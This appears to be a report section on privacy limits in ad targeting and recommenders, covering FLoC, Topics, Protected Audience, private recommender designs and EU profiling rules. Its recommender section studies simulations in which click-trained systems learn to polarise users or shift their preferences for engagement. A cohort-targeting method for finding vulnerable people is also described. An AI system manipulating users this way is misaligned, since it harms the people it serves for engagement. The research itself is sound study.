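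An advertiser who wanted to find a particular group could use a method that Basile Leparmentier, an engineer at the advertising company Criteo, described in January 2021. The attacker imitates the browsing of a typical member of the group, reads the cohort number that the browser reports, and targets everyone with that number. Leparmentier was worried about attacks on LGBTQ youth, but an attacker could find people seeking debt advice the same way, by visiting debt-advice sites for a week. Advertising companies had a commercial interest in seeing FLoC fail, as Digiday notes, but the method requires only a browser.

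How well FLoC would have protected vulnerable people depends on how strongly it grouped them together, and the evidence on this is more favorable to Google. Berke and Calacci tested whether cohorts revealed race or household income. They drew 520 samples that matched the US population, averaging about 22,000 devices each, and sorted the devices into cohorts of at least 30. Browsing habits differed significantly between racial and income groups, but no group was overrepresented in cohorts more often than expected by chance.

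Berke and Calacci offer three explanations for this surprising result. The differences in browsing may have been too small to affect the cohorts, or FLoC may have grouped people by interests unrelated to race and income. It may also have failed to group people by their interests. In that case, FLoC would have protected people because it was nearly useless to advertisers, and Google's 95% figure would be hard to believe.

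The trial suggests that the cohorts carried some information, though perhaps not much. Turati and colleagues report that Criteo could identify the leading interests of a cohort of about 10,000 users. Those interests shifted from gaming towards technology and news over five weeks. CafeMedia, which manages advertising for websites, found that some groups of cohorts leaned towards business and others towards leisure. But several of its keyword lists are hard to interpret, such as one that includes "music", "support", "grade" and "questions".

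The result on race is also weak evidence about addiction or debt. Race affects browsing only indirectly, while a person with a gambling problem is likely to visit gambling sites. But FLoC counted each domain only once, so a betting site that someone opened 200 times in a week counted the same as one opened once by accident, and either was a single entry among dozens of ordinary sites. The cohorts that Google tested may therefore have been a weaker guide to addiction than Cyphers feared.

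Google intended to improve the algorithm, though, and better grouping would have helped honest and exploitative advertisers alike. If cohorts found willing buyers 95% as well as cookies did, as Google claimed, they might have found people in distress nearly as well. Google tested audiences such as cooking enthusiasts, so its figure doesn't settle this, but it does show that the company wanted cohorts to work nearly as well as cookies. If a limit on user data preserves nearly all the value of targeting, it is unlikely to remove much of advertisers' power to exploit people.

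FLoC would even have given some sites more information about their visitors. A small shop with no access to tracking data could have read a new visitor's cohort and asked an outside service what people in that cohort tend to like. Rescorla points out that this would have undermined browsers that already blocked third-party cookies. Cyphers objects that people have a right to show different sides of themselves in different places, and that a retailer has no need to know whether a customer has been reading about treatment for depression.

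Berke and Calacci recommend basing ads on the page a person is reading. *The New York Times* stopped selling personalized advertising through automated exchanges in Europe after new privacy rules took effect, and its advertising revenue there did not fall. Ads chosen this way can still exploit people, because an article about gambling debts attracts readers who have them. But the next site those readers visit receives no information about what they read.

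In its proposal to WICG, a group that develops new web features, Google acknowledged that FLoC "will never be able to prevent all misuse" and said that sites using cohorts would have to ensure that they treated people fairly. To check cohorts more thoroughly for sensitive traits, Google would have needed to know how many members had each trait, which it admitted could be intrusive. Cyphers objected more sharply that Google would have had to run huge audits using data on people's race, health and finances to keep that same information from advertisers.

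Google canceled FLoC on January 25, 2022, and announced its replacement, Topics. Goel's *Get to know the new Topics API for Privacy Sandbox* (2022) attributed the change to lessons from the trial and widespread feedback, but gave few details. IAPP's *Google changes plans to replace third-party cookies* (2022), which summarizes a *Financial Times* report, said the company cited privacy concerns. Google's *Topics* (2022), a February notice to advertisers, said the company had found a way to make interest-based advertising more private.

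## Topics and Protected Audience, and why Google retired them

In 2022, Google began public tests of two more designs from the Privacy Sandbox, its collection of tools to replace third-party cookies. Topics, which replaced FLoC, gave advertisers a few of a person's interests from a fixed list. Protected Audience let a shop advertise on other sites to people who had visited its own site. Google confirmed in April 2025 that it would keep third-party cookies, and announced in October that it would retire both designs.

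### How Topics worked

A topic is a readable label such as "Country Music" or "Vegetarian Cuisine", whereas FLoC identified each cohort only by a number. The list has about 470 topics, according to the trade publication PPC Land. Google had people choose the topics by hand and leave out sensitive categories such as ethnicity and sexual orientation.

Google's *Topics API for Web* explains how the browser chose a person's topics. The browser matched the name of each site the person visited to topics, using a hand-made list for 50,000 popular sites and a small model for the rest. It counted only sites whose code used Topics. Each week, it selected the person's top five topics, ranking those that advertisers found useful above the others and sorting by frequency within each group.

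A site or advertising company that asked for topics received at most three, one for each of the past three weeks. The browser picked each at random from that week's five, but 5% of the time it picked from the whole list. It also withheld topics that the company had not itself encountered on sites the person visited. If someone visited a gardening site and a tennis site, a company with code only on the gardening site could not learn about the person's interest in tennis.

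The random answers did very little to protect people's privacy. Leaving aside the withheld topics, a site had a 19% chance each week of receiving any given one of a person's five topics, and about a 0.01% chance of receiving any given topic outside those five. The ratio is nearly 1,800, which corresponds to a privacy budget of about 7.5 for a single week, a level at which differential privacy guarantees almost no protection.

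Any protection against manipulation therefore had to come from the list of topics, which was short and left out the most sensitive subjects. But an ordinary topic can still be evidence of a weakness. Suppose a topic is in the top five for 40% of people in financial distress and 10% of everyone else. If 2% of all people are in distress, then about 7.5% of the people for whom a site receives that topic are in distress. The lender in the FLoC example pays one cent per view and earns 20 cents when the viewer is in distress. By showing its ad to people with this topic, it would earn an average of about 1.5 cents per view, a profit of about half a cent.

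Topics seems to have been much better than FLoC at hiding individuals. Different sites usually received different picks from the same five topics, which made it hard to match a visitor across sites. *A Public and Reproducible Assessment of the Topics API on Real Data* (2024) used real browsing histories to test whether each person's visits to different sites could be linked from topics alone. The links were correct for 2% of users after one observation, 3% after two and 4% after three. With FLoC, more than 95% of four-week samples had a unique sequence of cohorts. The figures are not directly comparable, because a tracker may fail to match even a unique record. The risk from Topics grew with time, because a tracker could keep collecting new topics every week.

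### The auction inside the browser

Protected Audience was for retargeting, which means advertising to people who have already visited the advertiser's site. In Google's example, someone looks at mountain bikes on a bike shop's site, and the shop asks their browser to join an interest group called "Mountain Bikes". The browser could store the membership for up to 30 days at first, and later for up to 90.

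When the same person opens a news site, their browser holds an auction for the ad space. Code from the shop or its advertising company calculates a bid, and code from the seller of the space scores the bids. The highest-scoring ad then competes with ads sold in the usual way. Google wanted to let the shop reach the person without either site learning what that person had done on the other.

An ad also had to reach a minimum audience before it could win, so that nobody could write an ad for one person. Google's documentation sets the final threshold at 50 users who have seen the ad in the past 30 days, with the browser's information updated every hour. The count applied to the combination of the ad, the group's owner and the bidding code. During the rollout, the threshold was only 10 users and the updates came every 12 hours. Google planned to raise the threshold to 50 after it began phasing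 out cookies, but it later abandoned the phase-out.

Even the lower threshold never covered more than 20% of the standard version of Chrome, according to a November 2025 update to Hamilton's *PSA* (2024), an announcement to Chrome developers. Google postponed other protections to give companies time to adapt. For example, until at least 2026, it let advertisers keep receiving a report on each auction they won.

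A threshold of 50 would have done little against manipulation anyway. A betting site could put customers who had lost heavily into an interest group and show them a bonus offer on other sites. If the group had a few hundred members, the ad would easily pass the threshold, even though nearly all of them might be exploitable. The finished design would at least have made it harder to combine someone's behavior on many sites into one profile, which might have protected people whose weaknesses don't show on any single site.

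### What advertisers and publishers lost

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) feared that removing cookies would favor Google's advertising business over its rivals. In 2022, Google made legally binding commitments to the CMA, which included testing the new tools. Chrome sorted about a tenth of its traffic into labeled groups for the tests in the first half of 2024. Some browsers represented the existing system with cookies, others represented the new tools without cookies, and a small group had neither.

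Google and 24 other companies and research teams sent in reports. The CMA's *Testing of Google's Privacy Sandbox proposals* (2025) compares the new tools with cookies:

| Measure | Google's tests | Other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisers' spending | −11% and −14% on two ad-buying services | −42%, −60% and −67% |
| Publishers' revenue per ad shown | −15% and −27% on two ad-selling services | −30% in the median test, ranging from about −20% to −50% |
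| Delay in showing ads | Not reported | +19% to about +200% |

The other companies lost more spending partly because they focus on retargeting. Spending on retargeting also fell by about half on one of Google's services. Google also measured conversions per dollar, which in the 2024 test were 97% of the level with cookies on one service and 68% on the other. It had once promised at least 95% with FLoC.

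Topics added very little. Three ad-buying companies tested whether it helped once cookies were gone, and each found minimal improvement. Two ad-selling companies measured about 4% more revenue per ad with Topics than with ads matched only to the page, but the requests that came with topics may have been more valuable anyway. Google had reported more encouraging results for interest-based ads, with spending down by only 2–7% and conversions per dollar down by 1–3%. But Google combined Topics with page information and publishers' own visitor identifiers, so its results do not show that Topics contributed much.

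These figures are rough estimates of what would have happened if cookies had disappeared. The tools looked worse because few publishers had adopted them, but they also looked better because some cookie data leaked into the groups without cookies. Advertisers could also move their budgets to browsers that still had cookies, which a full phase-out would have prevented. The losses may have been small for advertisers as a whole. Kobayashi, Johnson and Gu, whose trial the CMA includes, estimated that this kind of retargeting produced only 4.4% of advertisers' conversions. Protected Audience would have preserved about a fifth of those, though that estimate is imprecise.

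None of the tests measured manipulation. A fall in clicks or spending may mean that fewer people saw ads that exploited them, or that fewer saw ads for things they wanted. The small gain from Topics suggests that the typical advertiser learned little from it, but that may not apply to a lender looking for people in distress. Chrome had assigned browsers to the groups at random, so researchers could have compared how often people in each group took out high-interest loans or asked for refunds, though they would have needed very large samples and cooperation from lenders and shops.

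### How Google abandoned the tools

In July 2024, Google dropped its plan to remove third-party cookies and said it would ask users to choose instead. The CMA records that Google dropped the plan to ask users in April 2025. On October 17, 2025, the CMA released Google from its commitments. According to AdExchanger's *Google Pulls The Plug On Topics, PAAPI And Other Major Privacy Sandbox APIs*, all 15 respondents to the CMA's consultation had objected.

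Google announced the retirement the same day. *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies* (Chavez, 2025) cited feedback about the tools' expected value and their "low levels of adoption". Google planned to remove them from Chrome with version 150, in July 2026.

By then, hardly anyone was using Protected Audience. Jensen (2025), in *Intent to Deprecate and Remove*, reported that requests to add people to interest groups had fallen almost a hundredfold since Google decided to keep cookies. Auctions had fallen more than tenfold, and almost none of the remaining ones had a winner.

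The most detailed record of actual use is *The Rise and Fall of Google's Privacy Sandbox* (Grib, Verna and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the Politecnico di Torino and the University of Trieste. Their program visited the 10,000 most popular websites every week from June 23, 2025, to January 5, 2026, accepted each site's cookie banner where it could, and recorded which tools the site's code tried to use.

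Protected Audience fell from about 8% of sites in late June to almost none by early August. Topics declined slowly and was still on nearly a fifth of sites in January. Only a few companies were responsible for this use. Of 265 organizations that had enrolled to use the restricted tools, 50 called any Privacy Sandbox tool in the first week and 41 did in the last. 75% of sites still had ordinary, long-lasting third-party cookies.

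Grib and colleagues extended the measurements to July 13, 2026, and found little further change. Because they used a 2025 version of Chrome throughout, these later figures show what sites' code requested, not what an up-to-date browser would have provided.

### Why so few companies used them

Low value to advertisers is a good explanation for why Topics failed, but it explains less about Protected Audience. In Kobayashi, Johnson and Gu's trial, Protected Audience recovered 46% of the clicks that advertisers lost without cookies. According to the CMA, they attribute much of the remaining loss to the small number of ad sellers that had adopted the tool.

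Technical complexity helps explain why adoption was so low. An auction in the browser required changes by advertisers, publishers and the companies between them, and it often delayed the ads. Partitioned cookies, a much simpler Privacy Sandbox tool, were on about half of all sites. A partitioned cookie is a third-party cookie that the browser keeps separate for each site, so a company can't use it to follow someone from one site to the next. A company creates one by adding a single setting to an ordinary cookie. Simplicity may not be the only reason they spread, because companies could adopt them in Chrome without giving up ordinary cookies.

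Competitors also distrusted Google, which wrote the rules of the auction and sold advertising under them. PPC Land reports that some complained that Google's own system for publishers would receive information that theirs would not. In two companies' tests, Google's share of spending on ad space at least roughly tripled. The CMA doubted that the increase would have lasted, because few of Google's rivals were ready for the tests.

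A limit on cookies would also have left Google's records of its own users intact. Google's tests implied that its search engine would lose less than 10% of its revenue and YouTube between 10% and 20%. If advertisers had moved their money to large platforms with their own detailed user records, the limit might have increased the use of precise targeting.

The timing suggests that the survival of cookies mattered most. Earlier studies cited by Grib and colleagues found Topics on 30–40% of sites during the testing phases, and Protected Audience on up to 25%. The tools were already complex and Google was a competitor then too, but companies expected cookies to disappear. Some of this early use would probably have ended anyway, since Google gave companies grants to take part in the tests.

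Companies were leaving well before Google announced the retirement in October 2025, as Grib and colleagues emphasize. Their measurements began two months after Google had confirmed that cookies would stay, so the early departures fit the view that companies lost interest once they no longer needed a replacement.

### When a more precise option remains

The test results show that publishers had little reason to switch from cookies. On one of Google's ad-selling services, ad space that earned $1.00 with cookies earned about 73 cents with the new tools and 60 cents with neither. A publisher would therefore gain 13 cents by adopting the tools if cookies disappeared, but would lose 27 cents by relying on them while cookies remained. Better tools could narrow that 27-cent gap, but a publisher would still choose cookies unless it closed completely.

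An advertiser that gives up cookies while its rivals keep them has a further disadvantage. The rivals can tell which viewers are likely to buy and can bid more for them, leaving the less promising viewers to everyone else. The CMA warned that this could make some tests overstate the cost of removing cookies for everyone. So a company might be ruined by adopting a cap alone, even if it could afford one that its competitors also had to follow.

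The same reasoning applies to a cap meant to prevent manipulation. If exploiting people is profitable, a company that gives up the information needed to do it loses that income to competitors that keep the information. The company could try to win customers by advertising its restraint, but people can rarely tell what information a company used to choose an ad.

A browser can impose a limit without advertising companies' agreement. Mozilla's Firefox partitions third-party cookies by default. When Grib and colleagues repeated their visits with Firefox, they found partitioned cookies on about 70% of sites, the same share that had ordinary third-party cookies in Chrome. Google could have imposed a similar limit on many more people, but it would have been restricting its own competitors. Mozilla has no advertising business of comparable size to protect.

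## Recommender systems that know less about each user

A recommender for news or videos serves the same person repeatedly. Like an advertiser, it can exploit the person's existing weaknesses, but it may also benefit from changing what they want so that they are easier to please. Simulations from 2021 and 2022 showed how training for clicks can produce this behavior. One proposed remedy is to penalize such changes while letting the system keep its information about users. The alternative is to limit that information, which makes recommendations worse. How much worse depends heavily on whose data is limited.

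### Recommenders that change their users

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, call it "user tampering" when a recommender manipulates people's opinions to get more clicks later. To test for it, they imagine training the same system in a world where recommendations had no effect on what people want. If the real system ever makes a different recommendation from the imagined one, it is exploiting its influence.

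In the simulation, a recommender showed a user 30 articles in a row, each from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. Each of the five users had a starting probability of clicking on articles from each source. The strongest left-winger, for example, clicked on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. Some research suggests that seeing opposing views can polarize people on social media, so the simulation included a simple version of this effect. Whenever left-wing or right-wing users saw an article from the other side, they became more likely to click on their own side's articles, up to a limit of 75%. The recommender learned by trial and error to get as many clicks as possible. It knew only how many articles from each source it had shown a user and how many of those the user had clicked on.

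The recommender learned to spend roughly the first quarter of the session identifying the user's political leaning. In the second quarter, it showed left-wing users mostly right-wing articles, which got few clicks but hardened their views. In the second half, it switched to left-wing articles, which then got extra clicks. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It showed centrist articles to the centrist, whom it could not polarize. It used the same strategy on users who were not in its training.

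A much simpler rule got about as many clicks in this simulation. It showed random articles for the first third of the session, then only articles from the source the user had clicked on most. A company could therefore give up tampering without losing many clicks, but training for clicks produced the polarizing strategy every time Kasirzadeh and Evans repeated it.

An information cap seems like a natural defense because the strategy begins by profiling the user. Kasirzadeh and Evans did not test a recommender that keeps no record of individual users, but their numbers allow a rough estimate of how many clicks it would get. If everyone sees the same source and nobody's views change, the average is 0.22 clicks per article, whichever source it is. But a recommender that alternates left-wing and right-wing articles would polarize both sides at once, even if it didn't know any user's politics.

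| What the recommender knows about a user | Clicks per article, views unchanged | Clicks per article, views fully polarized |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| Whether they lean left, right or neither | 0.36 | 0.68 |

These figures exclude the articles needed to profile and polarize people. The cap halves the reward for polarizing, from 0.32 extra clicks per article to 0.16, but doesn't eliminate it, because alternating the sources is a form of uniform manipulation. Sorting users into three cohorts would not help, because the recommender would get the full benefit of both honest personalization and tampering.

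Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated users who gradually came to prefer what they expected the recommender to offer. Users with certain preferences chose more predictably, which made them easier to serve. A recommender trained to maximize engagement over the whole interaction moved users toward one such set of preferences. A recommender that considered only the next choice did the same, though less strongly, so making the system plan less far ahead reduces this influence but does not eliminate it.

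In both simulations, the researchers gave the recommender a way to gain by changing people. The results show that a recommender can find such an opportunity through training, but they don't show how often one exists on real platforms. Carroll and colleagues noted in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulation of preferences occurs in practice.

### Penalizing the change

Carroll and colleagues' remedy changes what the recommender is rewarded for, and leaves its information alone. The new reward is the sum of three scores for the items a user chooses:

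1. how well they suit the user's current preferences, which is the usual measure of engagement;

2. how well they would have suited the preferences the user started with;

3. how well they would have suited the preferences the user would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

A recommender that reshapes its users does well on the first score and badly on the other two.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Starting preferences | Preferences after random recommendations |
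|---|---|---|---|
| Considers only the next choice | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Considers the whole interaction | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Considers the whole interaction, with the new reward | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The new reward worked, but it cost 30% of the engagement that the unrestricted recommender achieved.

Because nobody can observe preferences directly, the method relies on an assumed formula for how people with given preferences choose among items. The designer also has to use data from earlier recommenders to predict how users would react to a new one. When Carroll and colleagues used predicted preferences instead of the true ones, they still ranked the recommenders in the right order, but the manipulative one looked better than it was, with a total score of 8.91 instead of 6.33.

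The hardest assumption to defend is that random recommendations show how people would change naturally. Good recommendations can lead someone to discover opera when random ones might never have done so, and the method would count this change against the recommender. Carroll and colleagues accept that it will penalize some harmless changes. Random recommendations also aren't neutral, because if most of a platform's videos are angry political clips, most of a random selection will be too.

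Penalizing changes in preferences also does not protect people who were already vulnerable. If someone already watches betting videos compulsively, more betting videos will suit both their current and their starting preferences. Capping what the recommender knows about each user could offer these people some protection, provided that the recommender cannot tell who they are.

The two remedies conflict, because penalizing changes in users' preferences requires modeling those preferences in detail. They might still work together if the designer modeled volunteers and gave the finished recommender only coarse information about everyone else. Xin and Jaakkola found in *Controlling privacy in recommender systems* that a moderate number of people who share their preferences openly is enough to give reasonably accurate recommendations to those who don't. That finding doesn't show whether volunteers'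 preferences change in the same way as other people's.

Later work shows that the best policy for limiting harm depends on whether users' tastes change. In *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, Chee, Kalyanaraman and colleagues (2024) consider a recommender that never shows harmful material, but whose users may find some elsewhere if they don't like its suggestions. If tastes never change, adding a penalty for harm makes no difference to the best policy. The recommender should show whatever people are most likely to click on, because each click keeps them from looking elsewhere. But if people come to like what they choose, this policy can do serious harm over time. The researchers tested policies that account for changing tastes, using real film ratings and simulated changes in taste, with parental guidance labels determining which films counted as harmful.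 These policies did up to 77% better than simpler ones at combining clicks with safety.

### When privacy costs little

Mironov and McSherry presented an early and influential design for a private recommender in *Differentially Private Recommender Systems*. They adapted leading methods from the Netflix Prize, a competition to predict how people would rate films. Their system first learns from everyone's ratings which films tend to appeal to the same people, adding enough noise to hide any one person's contribution. It then combines these patterns with a user's own ratings to recommend films to that user.

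The private version still predicted ratings better than Cinematch, Netflix's own system. In the first stage, each pattern is based on a great many ratings, so noise that hides one person barely changes the result. The second stage uses the person's own ratings without noise, so, as with joint differential privacy, users are protected from one another but not from the recommender.

More recent figures need the same caution. Parsarad and Wagner (2025), in *Privacy-Utility-Bias Trade-offs for Privacy-Preserving Recommender Systems*, tested four types of recommender on real ratings from MovieLens, a film recommendation site, and Yelp, a business review site. With noise added during training, neural collaborative filtering, which uses a neural network to predict who will like what, lost the least accuracy, less than 10% at ε ≈ 1.

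In *Privacy Preserving Recommender Systems Balancing Personalization with Privacy*, Jha and Gummadilli (2026) added noise during training and grouped customers into cohorts of several hundred. They report reasonable accuracy at ε ≈ 5. In their tests, neural collaborative filtering lost accuracy faster than a simpler method, the opposite of what Parsarad and Wagner found. Their data was synthetic, covering about 5,000 customers and 2,000 products, so the results from real ratings deserve more weight.

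The cohorts themselves could also help a shop manipulate customers. Jha and Gummadilli grouped customers using patterns such as whether they shop impulsively, and one group was "bargain hunters". Labels like these may help a shop choose suitable products, but they also point to customers who will respond to a fake countdown timer.

Unlike the budget in Apple's advertising simulations, these budgets don't limit how differently a recommender may treat two people. In Apple's simulations, ε = 1 gave worse results than no personalization. The same value of ε can therefore remove almost none of the benefit of personalization or all of it, depending on where the system adds noise.

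### When privacy costs nearly everything

Even protecting users' data only from other users can make recommendations much less accurate if each recommendation depends on only a few people. Machanavajjhala, Korolova and Das Sarma (2011), in *Personalized Social Recommendations*, studied systems that recommend people or products based on a user's contacts. If you have one friend and the system recommends whatever your friends buy, you can tell what that friend bought. They asked how accurate such a system can be if it must hide whether any two people are linked. They defined accuracy as the average value of the system's recommendations divided by the value of the best possible one.

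The proof compares good candidates with poor ones.

1. An accurate system must usually recommend one of a few good candidates. If there are hundreds of millions of others, some poor candidate must have a minute probability of appearing.

2. Adding or removing some number of links, t, would turn that poor candidate into the best one, and the system would then have to recommend it often.

3. Differential privacy lets each changed link multiply a probability by at most e^ε, so t links can multiply it by at most e^(εt). If the required increase is larger than that, the system cannot be both private and accurate.

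This gives the bound

accuracy ≤ 1 − c(n − k) / [n − k + (k + 1)e^(εt)],

where n is the number of candidates and k is the number of good ones. A candidate counts as good if its value is more than 1 − c times that of the best. In the researchers' example, a network has 400 million members, 100 of them are good candidates with c = 0.99, and t is 150. At ε = 0.1, accuracy cannot exceed 46%. If t were 50 instead, the limit would be about 1%. For recommendations based on shared contacts, t is roughly the number of contacts a user has, so people with few contacts fare worst.

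Real networks gave equally poor results. In a sample of 96,403 Twitter accounts, the system recommended people who shared many contacts with the user. For 95% of users, no private method could reach 3% accuracy at ε = 1, and for 79%, none could reach 30% at ε = 3. The limits were higher in a network of Wikipedia editors, but at ε = 1 they were still below 40% for at least 30% of the editors.

Despite this loss of accuracy, users gain almost no protection against manipulation. The tests on real networks left the user's own contacts unprotected, because users already know who their contacts are. The 46% example protects every link, but only one at a time. If two users' situations differ by 150 links, the system may be more than three million times (e^15) as likely to make a given recommendation to one as to the other.

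Banerjee and colleagues measured the drawback differently, by the number of users their system needs to group similar films correctly from noisy ratings. That number grows roughly as N log N if everyone has rated a sizable share of the N films, but at least as fast as N²/w if everyone has rated only a small number, w. For 10,000 films and 20 ratings per person, ignoring constant factors, the second formula gives five million users and the first about 90,000. More users are needed when people have rated few films because the system has to ask about films without knowing which ones a person has seen, so most answers contain little except noise.

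A platform with a billion users could manage this, but a new competitor could not. Strict privacy rules might therefore strengthen the largest companies. The rules still wouldn't stop manipulation in this design, because its recommendations use each person's real history.

### Limiting the recommendation itself

A limit on what the user finally sees does restrict manipulation. *Privacy-Preserving Personalized Recommender Systems* analyzes such a limit for a different purpose, to stop someone who intercepts a shop's recommendations from inferring the customer's tastes. The shop has to keep its recommendations to different customers similar, so it can show a harmful product to an exploitable customer at most e^ε times as often as to anyone else.

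The paper proves that the best policy under this limit uses only two probabilities. The shop ranks all products by how well they suit the customer and chooses a cutoff, then gives every product above it the same high probability of appearing and every product below it the same low one. The highest probability can be at most e^ε times the lowest, and finer distinctions would waste part of that allowed difference.

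Suppose a shop has 1,000 products and ε = 3, so that each product above the cutoff is 20 times as likely to appear as each one below it. If only the customer's favorite is above the cutoff, it appears 2% of the time. If the top 50 are above it, one of them appears 51% of the time, rising to 69% for the top 100. Lowering the cutoff therefore makes a good match more likely but the customer's favorite less likely. These figures are for a single recommendation, and the privacy budget grows with each new one.

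If prices are fixed, customers lose when the system knows less about them, because it recommends products that suit them less well. But some customers may gain if sellers set their own prices. A seller who knows that the system will show a product mainly to people who love it can charge more for it, and less precise matching weakens that advantage. The paper finds that more privacy can leave customers better or worse off overall.

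### Recommending to a group

A recommender can also start with no information about the individual. *Churn-Aware Recommendation Planning under Aggregated Preference Feedback* (Keinan and Ben-Porat, 2025) models one that has data only on what types of user exist, how common each type is and what each tends to like. The system suggests items one at a time to an anonymous user, updating its estimate of the user's type after each item they like. The user leaves if they dislike one. In this model, the best strategy is eventually to stop experimenting and offer what seems most likely to please.

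Each like weakens the cap on information. Suppose 2% of users have a gambling problem and click "like" on 80% of the betting videos they see, while everyone else likes 10% of them. The probability that a user has a gambling problem rises from 2% to 14% after they like one betting video, 57% after two, and 91% after three.

However, showing a betting video first would drive away 89% of all users, which discourages the system from looking for gamblers this way. The system could drive away fewer users by starting with something most people enjoy, such as football highlights, which would still help identify gamblers if they like highlights a little more than other users do. Preventing this would require a cap on how much the system may learn about a user within a session.

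Users can also form groups themselves, without waiting for a company to give up profitable information. In *OpenNym*, Checco, Bracciale and colleagues (2022) built a browser extension that lets many people with similar tastes share one account. The extension keeps a user's own ratings on their device, compares them with the public profile of each shared account, and logs the user in to the closest match. The recommender has data only on the account as a whole. If 5 of an account's 100 users have rated a film, someone who knows you use that account can infer only a 5% chance that you are one of the 5.

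Checco and colleagues tested the extension on the live MovieLens site, which needed no changes, and found that it improved personalization, probably because new users benefit immediately from the group's existing ratings. People who share an account get recommendations from the same pooled history, so the service can't target one of them through their own record. But the extension groups people by taste, so those with a gambling problem might end up in the same group, as with FLoC's cohorts.

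*Privacy through Solidarity*, by Biega, Saha Roy and Weikum, describes an intermediary that spreads each user's searches or ratings over several shared accounts, where they mix with other people's, instead of assigning each user to a single group. Choosing accounts at random would give the most privacy but worse results, so the intermediary usually picks an account with similar contents. For example, it would send a question about folk music to an account that already contains questions about folk music. Users can choose how much randomness to use, even for a single request.

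This design would protect people whose vulnerability shows only when someone combines information about different parts of their life. For example, a lender might want to find people who have recently lost a partner and are behind on their rent. If searches about grief go to one account and searches about rent go to another, the service cannot easily connect them. The design offers much less protection when a single topic reveals the vulnerability, because a person's searches about gambling debts would probably go to an account full of similar searches by other people.

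### Who loses most

People with unusual tastes get worse recommendations even without added noise. Kowald (2024), in *Transparency, Privacy, and Fairness in Recommender Systems*, reports lower accuracy for users with little interest in popular items. Privacy protections can widen this gap. In Parsarad and Wagner's tests, two of the four types of recommender lost the most accuracy for users with niche preferences, and a third became much less accurate for groups with little data. Machanavajjhala and colleagues point out that people with the fewest contacts lose the most when social recommendations are made private, and are also likely to have the greatest need for good recommendations.

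Some of this loss is unavoidable if a cap is to protect against manipulation. If everyone has to see the same recommendations, a film in sign language that delights 2% of users and bores the rest must pass the same 49-to-1 test as a scam that works on 2%. The system cannot apply a looser test to rare needs than to rare weaknesses unless someone labels which is which. People can still search for what they know they need, so they mainly miss things they would have liked but don't know to ask for.

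Whether a cap favors popular items depends on the method. A single list for everyone favors the items that please the most people. Noise can instead help less popular items. Parsarad and Wagner found that noise added during training generally narrowed the gap between popular and less popular items, while noise added to each user's data beforehand left the gap largely unchanged. The threshold rule guarantees every product some chance of appearing, however obscure.

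All these accuracy figures are imperfect measures of what users lose, because researchers usually score a recommender by how well it predicts what people went on to watch, buy or rate highly. Correctly predicting a compulsive viewer's next betting video counts as a success. Some of the accuracy that a cap removes may therefore be accuracy at exploiting people, but none of these studies separates that from accuracy that serves them. Field trials of unpersonalized feeds can at least measure how people's behavior and well-being change.

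Strict privacy can also make it hard to tell whether a recommender serves people well. Xu, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *What Unlinked Aggregates Still Prove*, consider an evaluator who knows what two recommenders would have shown each user and how many people bought each product, but not who bought what. The evaluator works out every way the purchases could have been divided among the users. If one recommender does better in all of them, it is better for that group.

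Even with exact totals, most of the comparisons this method settled involved a recommender that favors popular items. With differentially private totals for each product, it could not settle any comparison between two personalized recommenders. Combining the less popular products into larger categories allowed it to settle one. Detecting manipulation would probably be harder, because an evaluator would need to know whether the system steered a product to the people least able to resist it, as well as how many people bought it. Volunteers could provide this information by sharing their full records, if enough of the people at risk were willing to take part.

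## Laws that limit profiling in feeds and advertising

If one company gives up profitable information, it can lose business to rivals that keep it, but a law can bind them all. The European Union and China limit how feeds and advertisements may use personal data. Their rules on feeds let companies leave profiling on until a user turns it off, while some of the EU's rules on advertising are outright bans.

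### What the laws require

Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires only the largest services, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one version of each recommender "which is not based on profiling" (reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*). Profiling is the automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their interests, health, finances or behavior. The DSA's definition of a recommender (in the text published by the Council of the EU) is broad enough to include the ranking of search results. *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025) argues that the definition also includes the selection of ads, so users of these services should be able to turn off profiled ads too.

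In *Amazon EU Sarl v Commission* (2025), Amazon asked the EU's General Court to exempt its store from all the rules for very large platforms, or at least from the duty to offer recommendations not based on profiling. The court dismissed the case in November 2025.

An unprofiled feed can still differ from person to person. According to Digital Watch's *TikTok adapts to EU regulations*, TikTok's version shows videos that are popular in the user's area and worldwide, and lists posts from friends and followed accounts in chronological order. People in the same place get the same popular videos, much like members of a cohort, but the posts from followed accounts depend heavily on the individual. Someone who follows thirty betting tipsters will keep seeing betting tips with profiling switched off. Article 38 therefore limits what a system may infer about people without limiting how much their feeds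 may differ.

The DSA's two bans on profiling-based advertising apply to all online platforms except those run by small businesses. Article 26(3) forbids ads based on profiling with sensitive data, which include ethnicity, political opinions, religion, health and sexual orientation. Article 28(2) forbids ads based on any profiling if the platform is reasonably certain that the user is a minor. Both bans apply even if the user consents.

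The ban for minors is the stronger limit because it doesn't depend on a list of sensitive traits. The list in Article 26(3) leaves out debt, loneliness and grief, and ordinary facts can reveal the traits it does include. In June 2024, LinkedIn stopped letting advertisers target people in the EU by their LinkedIn groups, after digital-rights organizations complained that membership could reveal religion or politics. Group membership was a clue that people could recognize, but a system that combines hundreds of weak clues is harder to police, as the chatbot that learned to target users by their favorite color suggests.

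The European Union's regulation on political advertising (2024/900) goes further. Under Article 18, a company may use personal data to target or deliver an online political ad only if it meets three conditions:

1. It collected the data from the person concerned.

2. The person explicitly agreed to its use for political advertising, separately from any other consent.

3. It does not use sensitive data for profiling, even with consent.

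The first condition rules out data bought from brokers, and arguably also traits that a platform has inferred from similar people. The word "delivery" covers the platform's own software choosing who sees an ad. Without that word, an advertiser could select "all adults" and leave the software to find the most persuadable people. The regulation also bans targeting anyone the company knows is at least a year below voting age.

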